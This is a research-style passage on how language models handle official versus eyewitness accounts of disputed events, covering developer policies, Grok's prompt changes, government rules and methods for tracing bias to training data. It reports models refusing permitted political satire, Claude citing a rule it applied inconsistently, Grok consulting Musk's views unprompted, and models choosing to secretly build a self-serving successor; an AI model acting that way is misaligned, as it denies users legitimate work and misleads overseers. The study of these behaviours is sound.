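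The Political Compass Test has a scale from libertarian to authoritarian, but it doesn't measure whether a model defers to official accounts of events. A model can agree with the test's statement that "all authority should be questioned" and still report the police version of an event as fact. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that a single left-right axis is not enough to describe a model's politics. Adding questions about values would improve the description, but it wouldn't measure how the model handles disputed facts.

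Even the deference axis may be too simple. American conservatives tend to have more confidence in the police than liberals do, while liberals tend to have more confidence in public health agencies. A model could treat nearly everything a health agency says as true and most police statements as doubtful. Its average deference would look moderate but would not accurately describe how it treats either institution.

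### Whether "mainstream" means "left-leaning"

Some conservatives would reject the separation of the two axes, at least for the news media, because they argue that large American news organisations lean left. On this view, a model that relies on mainstream reporting takes on a partisan slant, even if its developer considers that reporting neutral. *AI's Political Architecture* notes this complaint about national media and adds that it is disputed.

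Some findings fit the complaint. In the AllSides experiment, articles from right-leaning outlets did better when they carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist one. Sakhawat and colleagues found that models often classified neutral news articles as left-leaning. The models may have been wrong, but a conservative critic could reply that they were right and that whoever labelled the articles as neutral shared the media's bias. The experiment can't settle this because it uses those labels as the standard. The result is another reason to be cautious about using models to grade slant, since a model that makes such classifications could mark an answer as left-leaning for summarising an ordinary news report.

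The reply to the conservative argument is that mainstream outlets often rely on police and military sources. The Canadian coverage of deaths involving police and the New York Times's coverage of the contras both drew heavily on officials. A newspaper with liberal editorials can still get most of its information about a shooting from the police.

Neither example refutes the complaint, because the officials in both studies included people who could disagree with the police or the president. Ziems and Yang's comparison of liberal and conservative outlets doesn't settle the matter either, because it leaves out the large news organisations between the political extremes.

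The two sides may both be right, because they mostly describe different parts of the news. Conservatives point to which subjects get attention and which opinions seem reasonable, while their opponents point to who supplies the facts about an incident. A model that learned both patterns would give answers that favour police reform but also repeat the police version of a shooting, which is the top left cell of the table. The screenshots of ChatGPT's answer about Renee Good show the other left-leaning combination, or at least what a critic took for it. A single example can't show which combination is more common.

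A model that moves away from the mainstream does not necessarily become more deferential to officials. Bot Mutiny reports that Grok's searches about the midterms turned up posts or pages from X in 41% of answers and a Christian conservative voter guide in 39%. Neither X nor a campaign group's guide is an official source, although X also carries statements from officials.

### Data that could separate the two

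One experiment would vary the outlet and the content of a report independently. Researchers could write two short reports about an invented shooting, one giving the police version and the other the witnesses', which disagree about whether a car was moving. They would attribute each report to a mainstream newspaper in some trials and a conservative one in others, then ask the model whether the car was moving. Answers that matched the mainstream newspaper's report whichever version it carried would show that the model favours the outlet, while answers that matched the police version under either newspaper's name would show that it favours the institution. Adding a left-wing magazine outside the mainstream would help show whether a preference for an outlet depended on its politics or its prominence.

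Real incidents could provide a second test if researchers chose some in which the official version suits the left and others in which it suits the right. In a police shooting, the official version usually suits conservatives. If a health agency denies that a vaccine caused a patient's death and the family disagrees, the official version is more likely to suit liberals. Let L be the share of cases in which the model states the official version as fact when it suits the left, and R the share when it suits the right. Then:

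Average acceptance = (L + R) / 2

Partisan difference = L − R

Suppose that one model accepts the official version in 70% of cases, whichever side it suits, and another accepts it in 90% of cases when it suits the left and 50% when it suits the right. Both average 70%, but the second has a partisan gap of 40 percentage points. If official accounts of police shootings suit the right, an audit that used only those cases would make the second model look less deferential overall, because it would accept 50% of them and the first model would accept 70%.

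The comparison would be fair only if the evidence supported the official version equally often in both groups of incidents. If health agencies were right in 90% of the chosen cases and police in 50%, the second model's pattern would match the evidence and show no political slant. Researchers would also need to ask people from both parties which version they preferred, because the researchers' guesses about what suits the left or the right could be wrong.

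## What developers tell models to do about disputed facts

A developer can try to influence how a chatbot handles a disputed shooting by writing down what it should do. OpenAI and Anthropic publish long policy documents that they use in training, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, publishes system prompts for its chatbot Grok. These documents are good evidence of what the companies intend but weaker evidence of how the models behave, because a model can break a rule or have tendencies the documents don't cover.

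### OpenAI's Model Spec

An early 2025 version of OpenAI's policy, the Model Spec, described the company's aim as "fairly representing significant viewpoints from reliable sources" under the heading "Assume an objective point of view", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook*. A model that follows this rule should give rival versions of a contested event, but only if they are significant and come from reliable sources.

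It's unclear how the rule would apply to the passer-by's blog in Port Ellery. A model might not treat the blog as reliable until a newspaper interviews her, or it might treat an eyewitness as the best source on whether a car was moving. If the model isn't told which sources are reliable, it will probably use the ranking it already has. Most of the models in Schuster and colleagues' experiment ranked government agencies above individuals.

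OpenAI also includes sample answers in the Spec. One approved answer in the October 2025 version introduces ISIS as a "designated terrorist organization" (OpenAI, 2025). Another, which criticises "conversion therapy" for gay and trans people, begins with what "major medical bodies" have found. Both answers use an institution's judgement as evidence, but neither institution is describing its own conduct. The examples therefore don't show what a model should do with a police department's account of a shooting by one of its officers.

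The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations that their instructions don't explicitly address. OpenAI organised the Spec around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this includes being truthful about what the model is unsure of. A model that followed this rule would not state a police account of a contested event as fact while the evidence was still unclear.

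Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the new text similar to the old in philosophy and practice. That makes a reversal on disputed facts unlikely. Mowshowitz also complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. The two 2025 examples have the same weakness, since few people dispute that ISIS is a terrorist group.

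Companies that build products on OpenAI's models can change much of this behaviour. When OpenAI released the February 2025 version of its guidelines, it said that users and developers could override most of them. A police department that built a public-information chatbot could therefore probably tell it to answer only from the department's own statements. Its users would then get the official account because of the department's instructions, whatever OpenAI had trained the model to do by default.

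In March 2026, OpenAI published a set of tests that measure how well its models follow the Spec. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) called the Spec a "north star" that the company was still bringing its systems closer to. A high overall score on such tests would be little evidence of how models handle contested events unless the tests included questions about them.

### Anthropic's constitution

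Anthropic calls its main policy document for Claude a constitution. It published the current version in January 2026 and uses it at several stages of training. Anthropic says Claude also uses the document to write some of its own training data. The constitution can therefore affect Claude's behaviour even when a developer supplies a different system prompt.

In the constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to give balanced information on genuinely contested questions, but to state the facts plainly when the evidence is clear. Anthropic also wants Claude to seek the truth even when this means disagreeing with experts. These rules would support treating the two sides in Port Ellery equally until decisive video emerged, and giving a firm answer afterwards. But they don't specify how much evidence is enough, which is difficult to judge in the first days after a shooting.

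Anthropic also tells Claude not to deliberately create false impressions through true statements or selective framing. John Elder's statement on George Floyd created a false impression this way, though he denied intending to deceive anyone. If Claude repeated such a statement in good faith, it would mislead its reader without breaking the rule.

In November 2025, Fortune reported that Anthropic's further instructions in Claude's system prompt included using neutral terminology, avoiding unsolicited political opinions, and being able to state opposing views well enough to pass an "Ideological Turing Test", which means that people who hold a view would accept the model's description of it. For police shootings, the rule on terminology could lead a model either to use the phrase "officer-involved shooting" because it sounds neutral or to avoid it because it hides who fired.

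Anthropic warns in the constitution that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect" the ideals it sets out, and promises to report the differences. The even-handedness tests described in the previous section cover only some of these differences.

### How the instructions compare

Google and Meta have published less about how their models should treat contested questions. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it wrote that it wanted the model to be able to explain both sides of a contentious issue. Google has not announced a programme like Anthropic's to train models for political even-handedness, according to *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) by the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about content.

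The table compares the other three companies' instructions. The xAI row describes Grok's prompts in July 2025, when the company changed them several times.

| Company | Which sources to trust | Rival versions | Unsettled facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "Reliable sources"; sample answers rely on official designations and medical bodies | Represent significant viewpoints fairly | Be truthful about uncertainty |
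| Anthropic | Follow the evidence, even against experts | Give balanced information on contested questions | State facts plainly only where the evidence is clear |
| xAI | Assume that viewpoints from the media are biased | Search for sources that represent all parties | Substantiate claims, including "politically incorrect" ones |

All three companies want their models to present rival versions of disputed events, not just the official account. They differ more on sources. OpenAI's wording could favour institutions that a model already treats as reliable, while xAI told Grok to distrust one kind of established source. xAI's instruction is a rare public example of a developer steering a model against mainstream accounts.

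### Grok's instruction to distrust the media

In May 2025, xAI told Grok in its system prompt not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media. Fortune (2025) reported that on 7 July the company added a more specific instruction to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". xAI also told Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" views if it could substantiate them. Lucas Hansen of CivAI, a nonprofit that teaches people about AI, pointed out that a new system prompt can change a model's behaviour quickly without a full update.

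Fortune reported that Grok's answers appeared to shift to the right over the next day. One referred to "needed reforms like Project 2025", a conservative plan for the US government. Grok also praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic remarks. xAI apologised and temporarily withdrew the new prompt, according to the technology news site The Decoder, which summarised an analysis by the New York Times.

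The instruction about media bias may have had little to do with the remarks about Hitler. The Decoder links the remarks to the instruction on political incorrectness. xAI blamed old instructions that a software update had reactivated for about 16 hours, including one not to worry about offending people. If xAI is right, the prompt it had published wasn't the only set of instructions in use, and outsiders who read it could not have predicted what Grok would do.

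On 11 July xAI told Grok to "not blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media". The New York Times found that Grok's answers then shifted to the right faster than before. On 8 July, for example, Grok answered that the number of genders was "potentially infinite", but by 11 July it called that idea "subjective fluff" and claimed that there were two. On 15 July xAI went back to an earlier prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers.

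Even after Grok shifted to the right, Americans in the reader study described in the previous section rated it the most left-leaning of the major models later that summer. The July examples are mostly about opinions, so they don't show whether Grok became less likely to accept a newspaper's report of an event.

Another change to Grok's prompt is closer to a dispute about facts. In May 2025, an xAI employee added a warning about "white genocide" in South Africa without the company's approval, which led Grok to repeat the claim in public. South Africa's government denies that any such genocide is happening.

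#### What the instruction would do in Port Ellery

Distrust of the media is different from distrust of officials. Suppose Grok finds the police release, the passer-by's blog and a local newspaper report that quotes both sides. The July instruction refers to "subjective viewpoints", so Grok should still accept the newspaper's factual reporting. If it discounted the whole article, it would lose the source most likely to have checked both accounts, and the police release would gain influence because it isn't a media source.

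By mid-July xAI had extended the warning about bias to cover what users of X, Musk's social network, say. It was also telling Grok 4 to search for sources that represented all parties when a question was controversial, which would help the passer-by by giving Grok a reason to look for her blog. The May instruction not to defer to "mainstream authority" would have helped her more directly, by giving Grok a reason to question the police.

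#### A habit that nobody wrote down

After xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, users noticed that it searched for Elon Musk's opinions before answering some controversial questions. When one user asked about US immigration policy, Grok's visible reasoning included a search for Musk's views. Grok didn't search for his views when asked about the best type of mango. The Decoder reported that Grok's official system prompt didn't include an instruction to consider Musk's opinions.

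xAI explained that when users asked Grok what it thought, the model reasoned that an AI had no opinions of its own. Because it knew that xAI had made it, it searched for what the company or Musk had said. The company then added an instruction that Grok's answers must come from its own "independent analysis", not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. The programmer Simon Willison identified this as the most relevant of the changes xAI had published.

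Grok sometimes looked for the views of one powerful man, although someone who had read only its prompt would have expected it to consult all parties. A chatbot could similarly search first for what the police had said without any developer telling it to.

### Government pressure in the United States and China

Governments can also put pressure on developers. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", telling federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and to acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars developers from deliberately building in partisan judgements unless users ask for them or can easily see them.

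In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to include the order's principles in their contracts for language models and to ask sellers for documents such as acceptable-use policies and descriptions of the model. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their buying procedures. The order lets a company meet part of the neutrality requirement by disclosing documents such as its system prompt. Such documents may not reveal everything that influences a model's answers, as Grok's searches for Musk's opinions show.

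The order applies only to models that the government buys, but a company that sells to agencies may prefer to give the public the same model. The order's first principle would support a balanced answer about Port Ellery. The risk is that a government judging a model's neutrality can also be a party to the dispute, as it was over the shooting of Renee Good. The order has no rule about whose account of such an incident a model should accept. The former Trump aide's complaint about ChatGPT's answer in that case isn't evidence that any agency used the order to influence the chatbot.

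In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, asked for public comment on a proposed policy about companies that secretly train models to produce "ideologically motivated distortions" when answering factual questions. Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, called the premise that companies do this speculative. If the commission adopted the policy, developers who don't sell to the government would have to consider it too.

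China's rules cover AI services offered to the public, not only those the government buys. Under measures in force since August 2023, providers must uphold "core socialist values" and must not generate false and harmful information or content that incites people to overthrow the state or damages the country's image. A provider that contradicts the government about a protest or an accident could therefore face legal trouble even if its account is accurate.

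A technical standard from February 2024 sets out two tests of when models refuse questions. Providers need at least 500 questions that a model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of them. They also need at least 500 questions that it should answer, on subjects including China's political system and history, and it may refuse no more than 5% of these. A model that avoided politics altogether would fail the second test. The standard therefore encourages developers to train models to give acceptable answers on sensitive subjects, which could promote an official account more effectively than refusing to answer.

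### Requests to criticise restrictive governments

In March 2026 the Oversight Board tested whether ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI reflect governments' limits on speech. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) covered the study in July. One request was for a protest flyer criticising a leader or institution, and another was for a limerick mocking one. Other requests asked for yes-or-no opinions or for material about violence.

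The Board chose five places that actively punish some criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States). It asked about four leaders or institutions in each place and repeated every request five times. Software sorted the 13,524 answers into refusals and compliance. A neutral or flattering flyer counted as a refusal. The software's labels matched those of human reviewers on 97% of a sample of 390 answers.

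The models refused 34% of the requests for flyers and limericks about the restrictive places and 14% of those about the others. After allowing for differences between models, places and targets, the Board estimated that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for the restrictive places (95% confidence interval 2.75 to 27.1). The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is very uncertain because the test covered only ten places.

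The results for individual models are less reliable because some of the Board's figures conflict. For example, the Board writes that Gemini 3 Flash refused none of these requests, but one of its tables shows the model refusing 25% of those about Taiwan.

#### Whether tuning caused the refusals

The researchers gave every model the same short system prompt, turned off the cloud companies' extra content filters, and sent all requests in English from an Australian address. The system prompts in consumer apps and the user's location or language therefore can't explain why models treated the two groups of places differently. The Board acknowledges that the study can't show that deliberate tuning caused the difference.

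That leaves pretraining and post-training, which may both have contributed. Models mostly learn to refuse requests during post-training, but pretraining can influence which requests they treat as dangerous. Much of the writing about criticising Thailand's king also mentions lèse-majesté, the crime of insulting a monarch. So a model could refuse to write the flyer as a side effect of safety training that taught it to avoid putting people at risk, even if nobody at the company wanted to protect the king.

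The results for Taiwan also suggest that speech laws only partly explain the refusals. Taiwan protects political criticism, but it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places, above one of the restrictive countries. Models may have been reacting to how sensitive the subject seemed.

The reasons models gave for refusing are poor evidence of why they refused. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to write a flyer about Turkey's president, it cited a rule covering "any political figure, regardless of country". But it wrote the flyer all five times when the target was Donald Trump or King Charles. Either the rule didn't exist or the model applied it very unevenly.

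Answers to the opinion questions suggest that caution played a part. Models refused 41% of these questions for both groups of places, but when they did answer, they were more likely to advise against protesting in the restrictive places. The model's reasoning mentioned "risk" in 57% of the answers that advised against protesting in those places, compared with 12% for the other places. Models were also more likely to recommend supporting the governments of the less restrictive places, so they didn't generally prefer restrictive governments.

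DeepSeek's models showed a more specific preference, for China. Fortune (2026) notes that regulators and researchers have warned for the past year about Chinese censorship built into such models. In the Board's test, all 60 of DeepSeek-V3's answers to the opinion questions about China were favourable to the country, as were 84% of DeepSeek-R1's 56 answers. Only 2% of R1's answers about Turkey were favourable, so it wasn't simply deferring to restrictive governments. The Board ran both models on American companies' cloud services, so filters in DeepSeek's own app can't explain the result. China's rules probably encouraged this preference, but Chinese state media in the training data could have had the same effect.

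The Board did not ask what happened in any particular incident. A model that refuses to write a flyer criticising Saudi Arabia's crown prince might still answer accurately about the 2018 murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi. It could report that American intelligence agencies concluded the prince had approved an operation to capture or kill Khashoggi, and that the Saudi government denies the prince was involved, without repeating the Saudi version as fact.

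## How to tell the effect of training data from deliberate tuning

DeepSeek's favourable answers about China could come from Chinese state media in its pretraining data, from post-training meant to satisfy China's rules, or from both. The same uncertainty arises whenever a model favours an official account. The cause matters to anyone who wants to change the answers, because a developer can rewrite a policy or a set of example dialogues fairly easily, while a tendency learned from billions of web pages is harder to alter.

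### Comparing a base model with its later stages

The simplest method is to put the same questions to a base model and to each version its developer saved during post-training. If the base model already gives the police version of most shootings, post-training did not create that tendency. The method works only if the developer publishes those versions, as the Allen Institute for AI does for its OLMo models.

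OLMo 3's post-training has three stages: supervised fine-tuning on example dialogues, preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that a program can check.

In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 3 7B on 4,442 requests for an arbitrary choice, such as "Choose a random popular butterfly". They made each request 30 times, then put the same choice into 30 everyday situations, such as picking a butterfly for a birthday invitation. They called a preference "deep" if the model kept giving its favourite answer in the new situations, and "shallow" if it did so only in reply to the original wording.

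The base model had deep preferences on 9.8% of the requests and the fully trained model on 12.6%, meaning preferences that persist across different wordings. Shallow preferences, which depend on the wording, rose from 8.0% to 38.9%. After supervised fine-tuning, the deepest preferences matched the base model's favourite answer 62.3% of the time, compared with 20.7% for the shallowest. If these findings about topics like butterflies carry over to contested events, an auditor who asks about Port Ellery in only one wording may be measuring a preference that post-training attached to that wording. A police version that the model gives under 30 different wordings is more likely to come from pretraining.

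Other tendencies appear almost entirely after pretraining. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) tested whether models change their answers when the prompt contains a misleading cue, such as a suggested answer. Four of the five base models did so 0.2% to 4% as often as their tuned versions. Pretraining could therefore produce a model's default account of a shooting, while post-training produces its tendency to drop that account when a user objects.

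The evidence is mixed on which part of post-training matters most. *Value Drifts* (2025) found that supervised fine-tuning generally set the values that Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models expressed, and that preference training rarely changed them. But *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) found that OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct's bias towards harmless options stayed flat through supervised fine-tuning and jumped during preference training. A related model, OLMo 3 32B Think, went through the same stages without the jump. The Instruct model's preference data consisted of ranked chat replies, while the Think model's consisted of ranked reasoning, so the text used in a stage seems to matter more than the type of training.

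The main confound in comparing base and post-trained models is that a base model continues text rather than answering questions. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) reports that Llama and OLMo base models didn't reply "yes" or "no" to political questions unless the prompt included examples. Vo and colleagues dealt with this by writing "Q:" before each question and "A:" after it. Any such format can influence the result, because a base model may continue the text as a quiz or worksheet. Part of the apparent effect of post-training could then come from comparing worksheet answers with an assistant's replies.

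A difference between training stages doesn't show that anyone intended it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) compared the internal activity of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 before and after post-training. The researchers trained the base model to reproduce the tuned model's activity on harmless text. The two then matched on most subjects but still differed sharply on topics politically sensitive in China. Llama 2 showed no such difference. This suggests that Qwen's post-training introduced the sensitivity, but the researchers declined to call it deliberate because post-training can have unplanned effects.

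### Correlating the corpus with the answers

Another method is to measure what a corpus contains and check whether the model's answers follow the same pattern. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) did this for political opinions in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*. They chose OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, three open models whose pretraining corpora don't overlap. They sampled between 145,000 and 474,000 English documents from each corpus and used two language models to classify them as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

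| Training text | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, main pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| OLMo 3, final part of pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| OLMo 3, supervised fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| OLMo 3, preference training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

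Over 90% of every corpus was neutral. The post-training text contained less political content than the pretraining text, but the political content it did contain was much more lopsided.

The true ratios may be higher, because in a test on news articles the sorting models recognised 75% of the right-leaning ones but only 59% of the left-leaning ones. Ceron and colleagues also checked the result by counting documents from news outlets with a known slant. Left-leaning outlets supplied 80% to 86% of these documents, depending on the corpus. However, 74 of the 94 outlets on their list counted as left-leaning, so the imbalance in the corpora is not much greater than that among the most visited American news sites.

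The researchers then compared the data with the models' opinions on eight policy issues, such as migration, welfare and the environment. For each issue, they scored a corpus as

S = (supporting documents − opposing documents) / (supporting documents + opposing documents)

In Pythia's corpus, for example, 1,061 of the sampled documents supported more environmental protection and 313 opposed it, so S = 748 / 1,374 = 0.54. To score the models, the researchers used 239 statements from voting-advice websites in seven European countries. They presented each statement in 72 ways and collected 30 answers to each version, or 2,160 answers per statement.

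Across the eight issues, the scores for the training data and the models had an average correlation of r = 0.88, where 1 is a perfect positive correlation. For OLMo 3, the correlation was 0.91 to 0.92 in the base model and 0.96 after supervised fine-tuning. For Falcon 2's base model, it was 0.88. Pythia's was 0.66, which is not statistically significant, and many of its answers were unusable. So in two of the three base models, opinions correlated strongly with the training data before any post-training.

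#### The result for "law and order"

The issue closest to police shootings is "law and order", which covers policing, criminal justice, public safety and surveillance. Nearly all the data showed a weaker stance on it than on any other issue. In Pythia's corpus, 1,140 documents supported tougher policies and 1,568 opposed them, a score of −0.16. Only OLMo 3's preference data leaned clearly further against such policies. The models also showed little stance either way, except for Pythia. The stance labels were least precise on this issue, at 69%.

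These corpora therefore gave the models no strong political push for or against the police. But Ceron and colleagues didn't measure acceptance of police accounts, which is separate from a stance on police policy.

#### Why the correlation doesn't show a cause

With only eight issues, a correlation of 0.88 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.46 to 0.98. A writer who favours more welfare spending probably also favours climate action, so the issues aren't independent and provide less information than eight unrelated ones would.

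The corpora are also too similar to show which one influenced a model. Falcon 2's corpus and Pythia's have a correlation of 0.997 on the eight issues, so Falcon 2's answers must have a correlation of more than 0.8 with Pythia's corpus, which Falcon 2 never trained on. One would therefore expect a high correlation whether a model learned its opinions from its own corpus or from any other large collection of English text.

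Correlation also doesn't measure how strong the opinions are. If a corpus scores 0.8, 0.4 and −0.2 on three issues and a model scores 0.4, 0.2 and −0.1, then r = 1, although the model's opinions are only half as strong. Post-training could have halved them without changing the correlation. Ceron and colleagues call their result associative, not causal, and say it doesn't establish that changing the data would change the model proportionally.

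### Adding, removing or rewriting text

To establish a cause, researchers have to change the training text and see whether the answers change. They can continue pretraining a model on chosen documents and compare it with a copy trained on other text, as in the experiment that trained Llama 2 on scripted Chinese news. If the two sets of text are otherwise well matched, the difference in answers is the effect of the chosen documents at that point in training.

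Timing is the main confound, because text used last in training can have an outsized effect. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues measured this with invented documents about how AI systems behave. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, then asked each what an AI would do in various situations, such as whether it would secretly build its successor to serve its own goals. The model trained on ordinary web text chose the bad action 45% of the time. Mixing in about 5.5 billion tokens about badly behaved AI throughout pretraining raised this to 51%. Adding only 0.5 billion such tokens at the end raised it to 74%.

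A tenth of the text had more than four times the effect when it came last, which supports the Nature referee's objection to the Llama 2 experiment.

Researchers can also take text away. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) tested where OLMo 2 had learned facts such as the capital of France. They took saved versions of the model from early in pretraining, edited the next batch of documents and repeated the training. When they replaced every document in the batch that mentioned both Paris and France, and did the same for the other facts, accuracy fell but stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above the score from always guessing the most common answer. To stop the learning completely, they had to replace every document that mentioned either name, which was 17% to 44% of the batch.

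Deleting the police release about Port Ellery and every story based on it might therefore leave the police version in a model's answers, because the model could produce a similar account from coverage of other shootings. Deleting a large part of the corpus would introduce a different confound by changing its mix of subjects and words. Nadkarni and colleagues checked for this by testing the model's answers about facts they had not targeted, which barely changed. Because repeating the same training gave slightly different models, they also ran each condition several times.

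Rewriting documents is more precise. In another experiment, Nadkarni and colleagues swapped "he" and "she" in documents that mentioned certain professions, and the models relied less on gender stereotypes to work out whom a pronoun referred to. The same technique could replace "officer-involved shooting" with "shooting by a police officer" throughout a corpus without changing anything else, so any change in the models' wording would come from the phrase.

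### Varying the data and the tuning together

An experiment that changes only the training data can't show how post-training alters the effect of that data. For that, researchers need four models: a base model trained with official text, another trained without it, and a tuned version of each. They can then ask all four about the same disputed incidents and count how often each model adopts the official version.

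| | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| With official text | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Without official text | 0.45 | 0.50 |

The effect of the data is the difference between the rows. It is 0.60 − 0.45 = 0.15 before tuning and 0.55 − 0.50 = 0.05 after it. The effect of tuning is the difference between the columns. It is 0.55 − 0.60 = −0.05 for the model that read official text and 0.50 − 0.45 = +0.05 for the model that didn't. The *interaction* is the amount by which tuning changes the effect of the data:

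0.05 − 0.15 = −0.10

Subtracting the tuning effects gives the same figure, since −0.05 − 0.05 = −0.10.

How much of the finished model's lean we attribute to data and how much to tuning depends on which we add first. The finished model scores 0.55, which is 0.10 above the base model without official text. If we add the official text first and then tune, the data contributes +0.15 and tuning −0.05, so tuning appears to reduce deference. If we tune first, each contributes +0.05, so tuning appears to cause half of the increase.

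Tuning moved each model by 0.05 towards the same middle value, shrinking the gap between them by two-thirds. No single pair of numbers for "data" and "tuning" can describe that effect. Averaging the two calculations, for example, would attribute +0.10 to the data and zero to tuning, even though tuning moved both models.

Comparing the stages of a real model gives only one row of the table. A researcher who saw only the top row would conclude that tuning makes models less deferential, while one who saw only the bottom row would conclude that it makes them more deferential. Detecting an interaction also takes many questions. The margin of error on the −0.10 would be about ±0.14 with 200 incidents per model and about ±0.06 with 1,000.

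#### Two real versions of the experiment

Tice and colleagues gave all their models the same post-training, so their results can fill in such a table. The percentages show how often each model chose a bad action when its system prompt contained only instructions on how to answer.

| | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| With added documents about well-behaved AI | 9.2% | 13.2% |

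The pattern resembles the invented one. Tuning lowered one figure and raised the other, and the gap between the rows shrank from 35.5 points to 21.7.

Including documents about badly behaved AI throughout pretraining made the model 6 points worse before tuning. After tuning, however, it was 8 points better than the model trained without them. Tice and colleagues suggest that examples of bad behaviour may make it easier for tuning to target that behaviour. If the same applied to official accounts, pretraining on many misleading police statements might make it easier to teach a model to attribute claims to the police. But the researchers did only one training run for each kind of data, so chance may have played a part.

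Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, fine-tuned OLMo-7B and Google's T5-11B on their own and each other's instruction data. They ran each of the four combinations three times with different random seeds, then tested the models for 32 biases known from human psychology, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data.

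This suggests that those biases, at least, come mainly from pretraining. However, OLMo and T5 also differ in size and design, so the experiment compares whole base models, not just their data. The main source may also vary from one tendency to another. Two models built on the same Llama base differed greatly in how much an outlet's name influenced them, and that difference must come from what happened after pretraining.

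### Tracing an answer to particular documents

Instead of changing the data, researchers can start from one answer and look for the documents behind it. Ideally they would delete a document, retrain the model and see how the answer changes, but nobody can do that for billions of documents. *Influence functions* estimate the result without retraining. For a training document z and an answer q, the score is

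I(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the penalty for predicting a text badly, and the gradient ∇L is how much that penalty changes with a small change in each of the model's parameters. The score is high when the parameter changes that make the document more probable also make the answer more probable. H, the Hessian, corrects for how sharply the penalty curves.

For a toy model with two parameters and no correction, suppose the gradient for the answer "the car was moving" is (2, 1). A police release with the gradient (1, 1) scores 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3, so it supports the answer. A passer-by's post with the gradient (−1, 1) scores 2 × (−1) + 1 × 1 = −1, so it counts against the answer.

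Real models have billions of parameters, so researchers can only approximate H. The formula also assumes that training has reached the lowest possible penalty, which it rarely does. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested how well the method works in practice. They trained small models with and without the sentences that supported certain facts, and kept only the facts that a model did not learn without those sentences. Then they checked whether influence functions could find the sentences.

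The results were good for some grammatical patterns and poor for facts. At best, 35% of the ten highest-scoring sentences from one corpus mentioned both parts of the fact, compared with 26% from Wikipedia. With one version of the method, 66% of the top sentences from Wikipedia mentioned only one part, such as Paris without France. A list of documents identified as influencing an answer about Port Ellery might therefore consist mostly of pages that merely mention the town. Larger models may not be much easier to trace. Sindlinger and colleagues cite research on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters in which a document supporting the fact ranked in the top 500 in only 30% to 55% of cases.

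Different tracing methods can also give conflicting results. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim. Both a company accused of training on propaganda and its accuser would have a reason to do this.

#### Searching for exact wording

OLMoTrace, a public tool for OLMo models, searches for copied text. According to Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, it goes through five steps:

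1. It finds the longest passages in an answer that appear word for word in the training data.
2. It keeps the passages that are longest and use the rarest words.
3. It fetches up to ten documents containing each passage.
4. It merges passages that overlap and extracts that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how relevant they are to the conversation.

The search covers 4.6 trillion tokens and takes about four and a half seconds. It includes the post-training data, so it can show whether a phrase appears in example dialogues as well as web pages. It would be a good way to trace official wording in an answer about a police shooting.

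If OLMoTrace matches part of a model's answer to a training document, that doesn't show that the document caused the answer, as Liu and colleagues warn. Thousands of documents may contain "officer-involved shooting", and OLMoTrace shows ten of them at random. It also misses documents that make the same claim in other words. If a model learned the police version of an incident from 50 reworded news stories, OLMoTrace might find none of them.

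Many tendencies may have no single source. Vo and colleagues searched OLMo 3's fine-tuning examples for the origins of 1,590 preferences and could trace only a small fraction to a particular example.

### Changing the language or the system prompt

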